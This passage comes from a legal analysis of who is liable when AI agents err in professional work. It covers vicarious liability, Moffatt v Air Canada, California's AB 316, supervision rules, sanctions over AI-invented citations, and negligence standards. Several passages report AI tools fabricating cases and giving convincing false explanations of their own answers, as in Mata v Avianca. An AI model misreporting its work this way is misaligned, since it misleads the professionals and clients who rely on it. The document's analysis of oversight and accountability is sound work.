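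The same thing could happen at the advisory firm if a member of staff labelled the licence payment "annual" in a spreadsheet and the agent reasonably relied on the label. The firm might then be negligent even though the agent was not. In a system with several components, the final report could also be wrong even if each component handled its input reasonably.

Ramakrishnan does see one advantage in vicarious liability for victims of pure economic loss. In *Ultramares v Touche*, a 1931 New York case, accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client, and a lender that relied on it lost money. The lender could not recover in negligence because it had no special relationship with the accountants. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes". If an AI agent committed what would be fraud in a human, vicarious liability could give the victim a claim that is unavailable in negligence.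 He would prefer, however, to close the gap by expanding developers' duty of care.

The bank that lent money for the acquisition would not have that advantage. The agent misclassified the sale but did not commit anything like fraud. Vicarious liability would give the bank the claim it would have had against a human analyst, and an analyst probably would not have owed the bank a duty.

If courts adopted the extension, versions B and C would probably have the same result for the client. A competent analyst would have opened the contract, so the agent's error would count as negligent, and the firm would be liable whether or not anyone had reviewed the report. As in version A, this assumes the court would recognise a personal duty to the client. The extension would matter most if the reviewer in version B had checked the report competently but the error was too well hidden to find, because without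 the extension the client might have no negligent employee on whom to base a claim against the firm.

### An employee who misuses the agent

The client may be able to rely on existing law, because an employer can be vicariously liable for harm caused by an employee's wrongful act while using AI. The law firm Burges Salmon explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that the legal analysis is then the same as for any other act or omission by staff.

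In version B the obvious candidate is the junior analyst who reviewed the report. Reviewing it was part of the analyst's job, so the link with employment is clear. The client would have to show that the review was careless and that a careful one would have found the error. It may also be more doubtful than in version A that the junior owed the client a personal duty, because someone who reviews a report has arguably taken on less responsibility for it than someone who wrote part of it.

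In version C, nobody reviewed the report, but somebody may have decided to send it. If a manager released the 200,000 report without reading it, the client could argue that the manager was negligent and that the firm is vicariously liable. A senior manager who dealt with them directly is also more likely than a junior to have owed the client a personal duty.

The claim is harder to make if the firm has automated the whole process. One employee may have installed the agent after sensible tests, and another may have arranged for finished reports to go straight to clients, believing that a colleague would check them first. Each may have acted reasonably given what they knew, and their blameless acts do not together amount to a tort. The client would do better to argue that the firm itself was careless in running the system without checking its reports.

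### The output as the firm's own statement

A simpler approach is to treat the agent's output as the firm's own work. If software is viewed as an instrument, the agent's output comes from the firm in the same way as a letter printed on the firm's printer.

The Taskforce discusses this mainly in connection with chatbots. *New statement on liability for AI harms*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that whether a business is responsible for a chatbot's statements depends on the facts. The business could be liable if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf, or suggests that what the chatbot tells people is true. A court would probably treat statements by a chatbot on a company's website as the company's own. But someone who merely passes on text as AI-generated, and knows nothing about the subject, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy.

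The advisory firm's situation is very different from that last case. It charged 200,000 for a report under its own name, so the revenue figure is its statement in both versions B and C, regardless of who or what first typed it.

Treating the report as the firm's own avoids the personhood obstacle, but the client must still show fault, because a false statement is not necessarily a negligent one. The Taskforce suggests that courts assessing negligence should look at the careless acts that allowed the false output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than at the output itself. In version C, the client can point to the firm's decision to send out unread work. In version B, the firm arranged a check, so the client has to show that the check was inadequate or that the firm should not have used this agent for the task.

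### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known decision on this approach concerns a refund of a few hundred dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A linked page on the same site had the correct policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within days, but did not get the reduced fare. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

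In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, that would also have freed it from liability for what its human staff told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be suggesting in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

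Rivers then found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, as a customer, a duty to take reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that it had not done so. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Rivers treated the chatbot's answer as Air Canada's own, so he did not rule on vicarious liability or need to decide whether a chatbot can commit a tort. He also said little about what reasonable care involves. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot and mainly argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The decision leaves open whether a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would have won, or whether the wrong answer would have been enough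 to make it liable.

The decision also leaves open whether a contract term could have protected the airline. Air Canada relied on its terms and conditions but did not supply the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved the defence.

Lawyers disagree about how much the case matters. The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it a milestone, though an incremental one, because earlier law dealt with automated tools with preprogrammed responses. The legal academic Steve Hedley, in a 2024 message headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, describes it as a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. Hedley's caution seems right. Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented the airline, so the tribunal did not hear much legal argument. A small claims tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

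Air Canada's chatbot was also easier to check than a research agent, because the airline knew its own refund policy and could have compared the chatbot's answers with it. The advisory firm needed the research because it did not know how much of the target's revenue recurred. To find the error, a reviewer would have had to go back to the contracts and repeat part of the work. The Air Canada case supports treating the report as the firm's own in versions B and C, but it does not settle how much checking the firm should have done.

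### Duties that a firm cannot hand over

Some duties stay with a party even when someone else does the work. Mandagere lists examples from the Taskforce's Statement, including an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. If an NHS trust buys an AI diagnostic tool and a defect in it harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has taken responsibility for providing.

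The Taskforce added this analysis to the final version of the Statement. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce thinks a party that owes such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. The law firm Mills & Reeve points out that this party may then be able to seek a contribution from whoever was really at fault, such as the developer.

The advisory firm probably does not owe the client a non-delegable duty in tort. In the leading English case, Woodland v Essex County Council (2013), a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority's duty was non-delegable, partly because children are vulnerable and the school had taken them into its care. A company with millions to spend on an acquisition is not in its adviser's care in that sense.

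Woodland also required the contractor to have been negligent. In the Taskforce's hospital example, a careless developer could meet that requirement. If the developer was careful too, the court might have to ask whether the tool itself fell below some standard, which again raises the problem of choosing that standard.

Contract is a better source of the same protection for the client. If the firm promised to prepare the report with reasonable care and skill, it generally cannot avoid that promise by giving the work to a subcontractor, and it is hard to see why giving it to software should be different. In both versions, the client can then argue that nobody prepared the revenue analysis with proper care, without having to identify a negligent employee. The firm might answer in version B that a competent review of an agent's draft is reasonable care, but it has no such answer in version C.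 The contract does not help the bank in either version.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since January 2026, removes one defence that a deployer might raise. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

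The legislature was mostly guarding against a future problem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had used the argument successfully. It cited Moffatt as a failed attempt, but it attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline when it was Rivers's description of the argument.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that judges might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence (California Legislature, 2025). A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The advisory firm could therefore still argue that the developer sold it a defective product.

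The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). But the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, described it in comments that the committee quoted as a small step that would not make it easier for claimants to prove their case.

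AB 316 only removes the defence that the AI acted on its own, and a defence matters only once the claimant has shown a duty, a breach and a loss that the breach caused. The law also leaves the personhood obstacle in place, because a firm that argues software cannot commit a tort is not using that defence. It is arguing that the claim for vicarious liability lacks a required element.

The Act would add little in version B, where the dispute is about a human review. In version C, it would prevent the firm from blaming the error on the agent alone. The client would still have to show what a careful firm would have done before sending the report.

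## The duty to supervise junior staff and AI agents

In version C of the acquisition, nobody read the AI agent's report before it went to the client. The obvious complaint is that the firm should have checked it. This complaint does not require treating software as an employee, because the people in charge of the work were the ones who were careless.

A breach of the duty to supervise is the supervisor's own fault, and the client has to identify what the supervisor did wrong. Vicarious liability, by contrast, does not depend on how well the employer supervised. In version A, the partner might have picked an analyst who had never read a licence contract, failed to explain what counts as recurring revenue, or signed the report without checking what the figures were based on. The firm might have given the analyst no training, or nobody might have asked how the work was going. The client must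 also show that proper supervision would have prevented the loss.

A supervisor can be at fault when the junior is not. If the partner tells the analyst to rely on the sales summary and not to spend time on the contracts, the partner is at fault, but an analyst who follows that instruction may have done nothing wrong. The reasoning is the same if the partner gives the instruction to an AI agent, so this duty applies to deployers more easily than vicarious liability does.

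### Damages, discipline and sanctions

A client who wants compensation has to bring a civil claim. In the US, the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in choosing, training or supervising a legal agent. Software is not a legal agent, and courts in some states also require the employee to have committed a tort, which software could not do because it is not a legal person. The client can avoid both problems by arguing in ordinary negligence that the firm used a tool carelessly. English law has no separate tort of negligent supervision, so a claim there would be for ordinary negligence anyway. It would still need a duty of care that covers pure economic loss.

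A professional regulator can discipline a supervisor even if nobody lost money. Most US states have adopted some form of the American Bar Association (ABA) model rules of conduct. In the introduction to those rules, the ABA states that a breach does not by itself give anyone a right to sue, but may be evidence that a lawyer fell below the standard of care.

A judge can also punish lawyers who submit false material to the court. These sanctions protect the court and the other side, and any money usually goes to one of them, so the lawyer's own client may get nothing.

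Most of the decisions on unchecked AI work concern sanctions against lawyers. They are good evidence of what judges expect from a supervisor, but they do not settle when a client can recover a loss. A consultancy outside the regulated professions that never files anything in court would face only a client's civil claim.

### How lawyers must supervise

ABA Model Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers everyone else who helps them, such as paralegals. Both rules set separate duties for lawyers who manage a firm and lawyers who directly supervise someone. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out California's version of Rule 5.1. Managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the rules. A direct supervisor must make reasonable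 efforts to ensure that the supervised lawyer follows them.

A supervisor can also be responsible for the other person's violation itself. Under the American Bar Association's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022), which reproduces Rule 5.3, this applies to a lawyer who ordered or knowingly approved the conduct. It also applies to a partner or direct supervisor who learned of it in time to avoid or reduce the damage but took no reasonable steps to do so. A supervisor who did not know about the conduct can still have breached the separate duty to make reasonable efforts.

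Neither rule requires a supervisor to read everything. In its comments, the ABA accepts that informal supervision may be enough in a small firm of experienced lawyers, while a large firm may need more elaborate measures. It also tells lawyers to allow for the fact that assistants have no legal training and face no professional discipline, both of which are equally true of an AI agent.

It is doubtful whether Rule 5.3 applies directly to an AI agent. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015) covers a nonlawyer "employed or retained by or associated with a lawyer", which seems to describe a person. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", and some lawyers think the new word is broad enough to include software. The answer makes little difference, because the rules certainly cover the supervision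 of the person at the firm who gives the agent its task and uses the result.

A stricter rule applies to court papers. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a paper certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Courts treat this as a personal duty that the signer cannot delegate. A partner may therefore have some choice about how closely to supervise a colleague's research memo, but very little once the research is in a brief that the partner signs.

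### How auditors must supervise

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of US listed companies, has much more detailed rules. Its *AS 1201* makes the engagement partner, who leads the audit, responsible for supervising the whole team. The partner can ask experienced team members to help, but this does not reduce the partner's own responsibility.

AS 1201 requires supervisors to tell team members, before the work begins, what each procedure is for, how and when to carry it out, and what could affect the result. Supervisors must also direct team members to report significant accounting problems. They must then review whether the team performed and documented the work, whether it achieved its purpose, and whether the results support the conclusions. Supervisors must finish all of this before the audit report is issued.

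The partner must personally review enough of the documentation to determine that the audit went as planned, that the significant judgments were appropriate, and that the evidence supports the conclusions in the report. Beyond that minimum, the amount of supervision depends on the size and complexity of the company, the task, the risk of a material misstatement, and the knowledge and skill of the person doing the work. A first-year auditor valuing an unusual asset needs closer review than an experienced one counting cash.

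AS 1201 does not apply to the acquisition report, but its factors are a sensible guide to how closely to review the work. They point towards close review here because the price depended on recurring revenue, a wrong classification could cost millions, and a junior or an AI agent did the classifying. A partner who read only the finished report would have seen a plausible figure but none of the evidence for it.

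The standard also covers work that a partner cannot follow step by step. A lead auditor who uses another firm must obtain a written description of that firm's planned procedures, decide whether they need changing, and later obtain written confirmation that the firm carried them out. If that firm supervises a third, the lead auditor must evaluate that supervision. An AI system in which one component assigns work to others has a similar structure and raises the same question of whether anything checks the work those components return.

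The rules on specialists, such as valuers employed by the audit firm, may be even more useful. The auditor and the specialist must agree in advance who will test the data and who will evaluate the assumptions. The auditor then compares the specialist's findings with the other evidence and with what the auditor knows about the company. If the findings conflict with either, more work is necessary. This allows an auditor to supervise a valuation that they could not have produced.

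### Guidance on generative AI and agents

US lawyers usually start with the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, which applies Rules 5.1 and 5.3 to generative AI. Under the opinion, managers should set clear policies on permitted uses, and supervisors should see that lawyers and other staff are trained and follow those policies. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. The opinion mainly covers lawyers who put questions to a chatbot or a research product, so it offers little guidance on software that works through a long task alone.

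The UK's audit regulator has issued what it describes as the world's first guidance on generative and agentic AI in auditing. According to Prickett's *Auditors who use AI cannot blame the tech for mistakes*, the guidance covers where firms should and shouldn't use AI and explains why they won't be able to blame the technology for errors.

The PCAOB has been slower to address AI. *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*, from California's accountancy body CalCPA, notes that the Board's technology amendments do not specifically cover AI or how firms govern their AI tools. Firms assume that the existing standards allow AI if they validate it properly. They have mostly used it for modest tasks. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI* reports that some firms told the Board their staff could use it for administrative documents and first drafts of memos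 and presentations. The Board was researching whether it needed new guidance or standards.

*Reviewing the rules on liability for AI harms* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council in England has consulted on whether lawyers who put their names to court documents prepared with AI should have to declare its use, or whether their existing duties are enough. With a declaration, a supervisor would at least know what to look for. Leslie Levin, a law professor quoted in the ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations*, points out that a lawyer generally can't tell from reading a brief whether AI helped to write it.

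### Ayinde v Haringey

The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two cases in which lawyers had given English judges false citations. In the first, a man sued Haringey council for not giving him temporary housing. Sarah Forey, a pupil (trainee) barrister, drafted and signed the legal argument, which cited five cases that do not exist and described a council's power to provide housing as a duty.

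Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had hired Forey, did not normally check barristers' citations and did not check hers. In February the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases, and the centre's paralegal repeatedly asked Forey for copies. In March Forey drafted a reply that called the errors "cosmetic" and asked the centre to review it. Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the centre, told the paralegal to send it after changing "me" and "I" to "we". A judge ordered Forey and the centre each to pay the council £2,000 in wasted costs.

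The High Court never established where the false cases came from. Forey denied using AI tools for research, though she said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The court thought she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would have justified contempt proceedings, but the court decided not to start them, partly because proceedings against her alone could not resolve the questions the case raised about the people who had trained and supervised her. Forey said nobody had checked her written work, but her chambers, the group of barristers she worked with, disputed that she had lacked supervision.

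The court referred Forey to her regulator and asked it to consider whether her supervisors had followed the rules on training pupils. The court cleared the paralegal completely, because she had passed every problem on and done what Amadigwe told her. It referred Amadigwe to the solicitors' regulator over his inadequate response to the council's letters, which is a concern about monitoring, and over what he had done to satisfy himself that Forey was competent for the job, which is a concern about selection. The judges referred him even though they accepted that the centre was an overstretched charity.

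The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, and many of the others did not support the argument. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the case. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had used it without checking it. The court referred the solicitor and his firm to the regulator. It did not refer a barrister who had seen the material but had advised against the application and taken no further part.

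The most important passage for supervisors generally compares AI with a trainee. Lawyers who rely on AI research, whether their own or someone else's, must check it against authoritative sources, just as they must check a trainee's work. The court also required managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures to ensure that everyone understands this duty, and warned that judges in future cases may ask whether those leaders have done so.

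### Johnson v Dunn

In the main American case, a supervisor introduced the error. In May 2025 the law firm Butler Snow, defending a former head of Alabama's prison system, filed two motions containing five false citations. William Cranford drafted both and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford proofread the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, had not read the first motion. He approved the second within about fifteen minutes, after a brief scan that skipped the legal authorities.

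Cranford did not usually check citations that his superiors had added. Lunsford assumed that whoever added a citation had verified it. The group's system was designed for seniors to correct juniors, so nobody was looking for the mistake when a partner made it.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama found that three lawyers, Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, had behaved in a way equivalent to bad faith. She publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to send her order to their clients, and to opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She did not fine them, because so many earlier fines had failed to deter other lawyers. Cranford and Lunsford received the same sanctions as Reeves, although neither had known that Reeves had used ChatGPT. Manasco released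 two other lawyers who were named on the motions but had played no part in them.

She also released the firm. Since June 2023, Butler Snow had required its lawyers to get written permission before using such tools for research and to check the results in full, and Reeves had ignored both requirements. After the errors came to light, the firm checked the group's other filings and paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to do the same. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no more invented ones.

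Other firms may not be able to rely on that outcome. Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, but it exempts motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and these were discovery motions. Manasco therefore had to use the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. A client suing for negligence would not have to prove bad faith, and could also argue that the firm was vicariously liable for its three lawyers. *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (Loudon, 2026) reports sanctions of $10,500 in New York against a lawyer and his firm over an AI-assisted brief.

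### A supervisor who did not use the AI

In *Hill v. Workday*, Katherine Cervantes, a lawyer at a small California firm, signed a letter to the court that cited a nonexistent case and misdescribed another. The firm used CoCounsel, an AI research product from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters. Her supervisor, Lenden Webb, owned the firm, and his name was also on the letter. He had not researched, drafted or read it. When the court ordered an explanation, he assumed the order was not meant for him.

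In April 2026 Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who had already sanctioned Cervantes, sanctioned Webb for failing to supervise her. Kang fined Webb $1,001 and barred the firm from paying it for him. Webb also had to take at least four hours of courses, half on supervising staff and half on AI, and send the order to all the firm's lawyers and paralegals. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) notes that sanctions mainly for poor supervision appear to be rare.

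Webb had some reason to trust both Cervantes and CoCounsel. He had trained Cervantes and worked with her for seven years. A sales representative had told him there was "no way" CoCounsel could invent a case, although he had also read the maker's disclaimer about accuracy. Kang expected a supervising lawyer, at minimum, to read and understand every pleading and check its citations. He credited Webb for new training and citation-checking software, but remained concerned that Webb had described no specific procedure for checking the papers filed under his own name.

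Other American judges have rejected attempts to shift blame to subordinates or colleagues. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Another week, another AI hallucination sanction with a twist* describes a partner who blamed a contract lawyer and the junior who was supposed to supervise that lawyer. The court held that the partner could not delegate her duty to verify a brief she had signed. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) reports that a judge in Kansas fined the lawyer who took responsibility for a faulty brief $5,000 and two of his co-counsel $3,000 each.

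### From supervising a junior to supervising an AI agent

The High Court's comparison with a trainee is right about who must check the work. But a partner supervises a trainee partly by talking with them and getting to know them over time, and a firm that uses an AI agent needs other methods.

Over a few months, a partner learns that one analyst is careless with dates and another never admits to being stuck. A firm can learn an agent's weaknesses by testing it before using it for clients. The advisory firm could give it 50 contracts from old projects, including some with one-off payments that the sales summary described as annual, and compare its answers with the known ones. It could repeat the test many more times than an analyst would accept. The results apply only to the version tested, so the firm should run the test again if the developer updates the model or the firm connects a new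 database. An agent that succeeds on difficult contracts may also fail on easy ones, which a person usually wouldn't.

Instructions to an agent also need more detail. A sensible junior will ask what a vague request means, but an agent may choose an interpretation and carry on. The firm can define recurring revenue in writing, require the agent to open the contract for every large sale, and tell it to mark a payment as unresolved if the documents conflict. These instructions should improve the work, but they don't replace checking. The High Court doubted that telling an AI tool not to answer when it is unsure materially reduces the risk, and regarded checking against an authoritative source as the critical safeguard.

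A partner who doubts a figure can ask the junior where it came from. Asking an AI agent is less informative, because the agent can produce a convincing explanation of a false answer as easily as the answer itself. In Mata v Avianca, a 2023 New York case that the High Court discusses, the court ordered a lawyer to produce decisions that nobody could find. He asked ChatGPT to summarise them, and it supplied text for cases that did not exist.

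The agent's log is a better place to look, provided that the system records each action automatically rather than relying on the agent's own account. The log can show whether the agent opened the licence contract but not whether it understood the payment terms, so a reviewer still has to read them. Records also help supervisors show later that they used the agent properly. Judge Kang's standing order requires lawyers who use AI tools in his court to keep enough records to show this.

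Fear of dismissal makes junior staff more careful, and sometimes more honest about mistakes. As Desai and Riedl pointed out, software has no career to protect. A firm can instead limit what the agent can do. It can withhold email access and let the agent read the client's files but not change them. It can also require a person's approval before steps such as contacting someone outside the firm or releasing a report. These controls work well against acts outside the task, but they don't make the agent read a contract more carefully.

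The people who work with the agent, unlike the agent, have careers at stake, so it helps to make one of them answerable for each report. That person should record what they checked. "Opened the 20 largest contracts and confirmed the payment terms" is much more useful than a ticked box marked "reviewed". In *Johnson v. Dunn*, two lawyers approved a motion assuming that someone else had verified it, and a record of that kind would have shown before filing that the verification was missing. How reliably people catch errors when they do check is a separate question for experiments.

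Checking a random sample of the agent's work takes less work than checking everything, and it can show that an agent is generally unreliable, but it will usually miss a single expensive mistake like the misclassified sale. Suppose the company in the acquisition has 300 sales contracts and the reviewer checks 30 at random. If the agent misread nine of the 300, the sample has about a 62% chance of including at least one of them, and finding one would be a good reason to look further. If the agent misread only one, the chance is 10%.

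### When checking costs as much as the work

A lawyer can look up a case in a minute or two, and Judge Manasco thought that even a spot check would have exposed the invented citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Judges can therefore require lawyers to check every citation without making AI research pointless. That requirement is harder to apply to an analysis of revenue.

Suppose an analyst takes 15 minutes to read a contract and classify its revenue. The 300 contracts would take 75 hours. If a reviewer rereads them all after the agent finishes, the firm saves nothing on this part of the job and has also paid for the agent.

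The firm can shorten the review by making the agent's work easier to check. If the agent has to quote the payment clause and give the page number for each contract, a reviewer might confirm an entry in two minutes. The reviewer could read the 20 contracts worth more than 100,000 in full, in five hours, and confirm the quoted clauses in the other 280 in a little over nine. That is less than a fifth of the original 75 hours, and it would very probably have caught the 400,000 sale. The firm could also look for customers who had paid only once by comparing the total with customers' payments over several years, much as an auditor compares a specialist's valuation with the other evidence.

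This works less well for omissions. The agent may quote a clause accurately but miss a later amendment that cancelled it, and the reviewer will not know unless they look for amendments. To be confident that nothing important is missing, someone has to search the material independently, which can take nearly as long as doing the research. The same is true of broad judgments, such as whether the target's customers are likely to stay. The firm may do better to give this work to an experienced person from the start and use the agent for work that is easier to verify.

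High cost is unlikely to excuse a firm that did no checking. Amadigwe was referred despite a lack of resources, and Kang cited an Indiana case in which a judge sanctioned a lawyer who had said he was too busy to review a paralegal's draft carefully. Those lawyers owed duties to a court, and a civil court deciding what care was reasonable would probably give cost more weight. But an advisory firm that charges 200,000 for a report can hardly argue that reading the largest contracts was too expensive. If some of the agent's findings are too costly to verify, the firm can leave them out or, before the client sets a price, tell the client exactly which ones nobody has checked.

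## Professional negligence when an AI agent does the work

To win a negligence claim, the client has to show that the advisory firm's work fell below the profession's standard of care. That standard also determines how thoroughly the firm must check an AI agent's work.

### What a competent professional would do

English courts take the standard of care for professionals from Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures when a hospital gave him electro-convulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant or restraints, and doctors at the time disagreed about whether these precautions were wise. The judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else, and the jury found for the hospital.

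The same test applies to lawyers, accountants and other professionals, and it leaves room for different methods. If some competent advisers open every sales contract and others open only the large ones, a firm that does either is probably not negligent. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that the Taskforce expects courts to rely on expert evidence about what a reasonable professional would have done on the particular task, and to consider any regulatory guidance.

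Taken alone, Bolam could protect a whole profession that had adopted a bad practice. The House of Lords limited it in Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup and twice had trouble breathing. Staff told a senior doctor, who did not come. He stopped breathing, suffered severe brain damage and later died. The health authority admitted that the doctor should have come, but argued that she would not have put a tube into his windpipe anyway. Five of the eight medical experts would have inserted the tube and three would not.

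The House of Lords accepted the view of the three experts, so the family lost. But it also held that a court can reject professional opinion that does not stand up to logic, though the judges expected this to be rare. The test, as quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, is whether the opinion is "reasonable or responsible".

If most advisory firms sent out agents' revenue tables unread, a firm that did the same could call experts to confirm that this was normal, but the judge could ask the experts why they thought it was safe. Given the published error rates, they would need a better reason than the time checking takes. Following professional guidance does not guarantee that a claim will fail either, though breaching it may suggest negligence, as Vandercruyssen and Drawbell point out in *The evolving standard*. Some professions have guidance on AI, and Mishcon de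 Reya expect the surveyors' guidance to influence how courts judge surveyors.

### Judging the post, not the person

In Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority (1986), the Court of Appeal considered how much skill to expect from a beginner, a question Bolam had left open. A junior doctor caring for a premature baby had put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery. The majority held that a hospital doctor must show the skill appropriate to the post, however little experience he has. The junior was not negligent, because he had asked a senior registrar to check his work, but the registrar was negligent for missing the mistake. A later appeal to the House of Lords concerned only causation.

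The Court of Appeal applied the rule in 2017 in *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust*. Parents had brought their 13-month-old girl to an emergency department after seeing her eyes roll. The 25-year-old doctor never asked what had frightened them and sent the child home. The trial judge thought that only a more experienced doctor would have found out about this. The appeal judges disagreed because asking patients or parents what happened is a basic skill for doctors at every level.

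Lord Justice Jackson called the rule a compromise. It is harsh on beginners, but people who deal with them are entitled to expect certain general standards. Likewise, a learner driver must drive as well as a competent, experienced one.

He left open whether the same rule should apply to contract claims. A judge in a 1972 case thought that a client who chose a firm for its experience could expect skill to match. An advisory firm that won the work by advertising its expertise in AI-assisted analysis might therefore face a higher standard in contract than in tort.

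### An AI agent in the junior's post

If a firm gives an analyst's job to an AI agent, the natural extension of Wilsher is to expect work as good as a competent analyst's. The firm could not then excuse a bad report by saying the product was new or its staff were still learning to use it.

Jackson added that a health trust is liable if the doctor it puts into a position lacks the skill for the task. That idea transfers quite well to software, because a court can find the firm at fault for choosing the agent without deciding whether the agent was careless. In November 2026, none of the six models that Epoch AI tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A firm that gave a similar agent an analyst's job and left it to work alone would have trouble defending the decision.

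Jackson quoted the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes for the old principle that people are not answerable for failing to take precautions that an obvious defect makes impossible for them. The principle protects people who cannot help having the defect, such as someone who is blind. It would not support a defence that everyone knows AI agents make things up, because the firm could have given the job to an analyst.

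Asking for help is harder to reproduce with an AI agent. The junior doctor in Wilsher met the standard of care by consulting a senior colleague. Telling an agent to mark doubtful payments as unresolved has the same effect only if the agent identifies which contracts are unclear and someone competent then reads them.

### The client's claim and the bank's

The client can usually sue in both contract and tort. English law normally implies a promise of reasonable care and skill into a contract for professional services, and the firm owes a similar duty in tort because it has taken on responsibility for the advice. The duty in tort cannot contradict the contract, so the client usually gains little by relying on the tort duty.

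The bank that lent part of the purchase price has no contract with the firm, so it must show that the firm owed it a duty in tort that covers pure economic loss. The starting point is Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963). Heller, a bank, carelessly gave a favourable credit reference for a company, and the advertising agency Hedley Byrne lost money by relying on it. The House of Lords held that a careless statement can create liability if the speaker has taken on responsibility to the person relying on it. Hedley Byrne still lost the case, because Heller had given the reference "without responsibility".

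In Caparo Industries v Dickman (1990), Caparo had bought shares in a company and then taken it over, relying on accounts that the company's auditors had approved. Caparo alleged that the accounts were wrong. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed no duty to people deciding whether to invest, because the audit had a different purpose. Bird & Bird's *Bank references* explains that an adviser owes a duty only if they take on responsibility to an identifiable person or group and know what transaction that person or group has in mind.

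If the advisory firm knew that the lending bank would use the report to decide on this loan, the bank has a reasonable argument. Its argument is weak if the client passed the report on without telling the firm. Mondaq's *Gambling With Liability?* (2018) discusses a 2018 case in which the Playboy Club in London had asked for a gambler's credit reference through an associated company, to avoid revealing that the request came from a casino. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank giving the reference owed the club no duty.

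It must also have been reasonable for the bank to rely on the report. In Steel v NRAM (2018), a borrower's solicitor wrongly told a lender that a loan was about to be paid off, and the lender released its security without checking its own file. The UK Supreme Court held that a solicitor does not take on responsibility to the opposing side unless that side could reasonably rely on what the solicitor said and the solicitor should have foreseen that it would. Unlike that lender, the bank in the acquisition could not have found the error in its own records. But banks often hire their own advisers, and that could count against it. *Commercial Court Seminar 2024 Hidden Clients* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2024) notes that an adviser may owe a duty to someone other than the client if, for example, the adviser intends that person to act on the advice without other independent professional advice.

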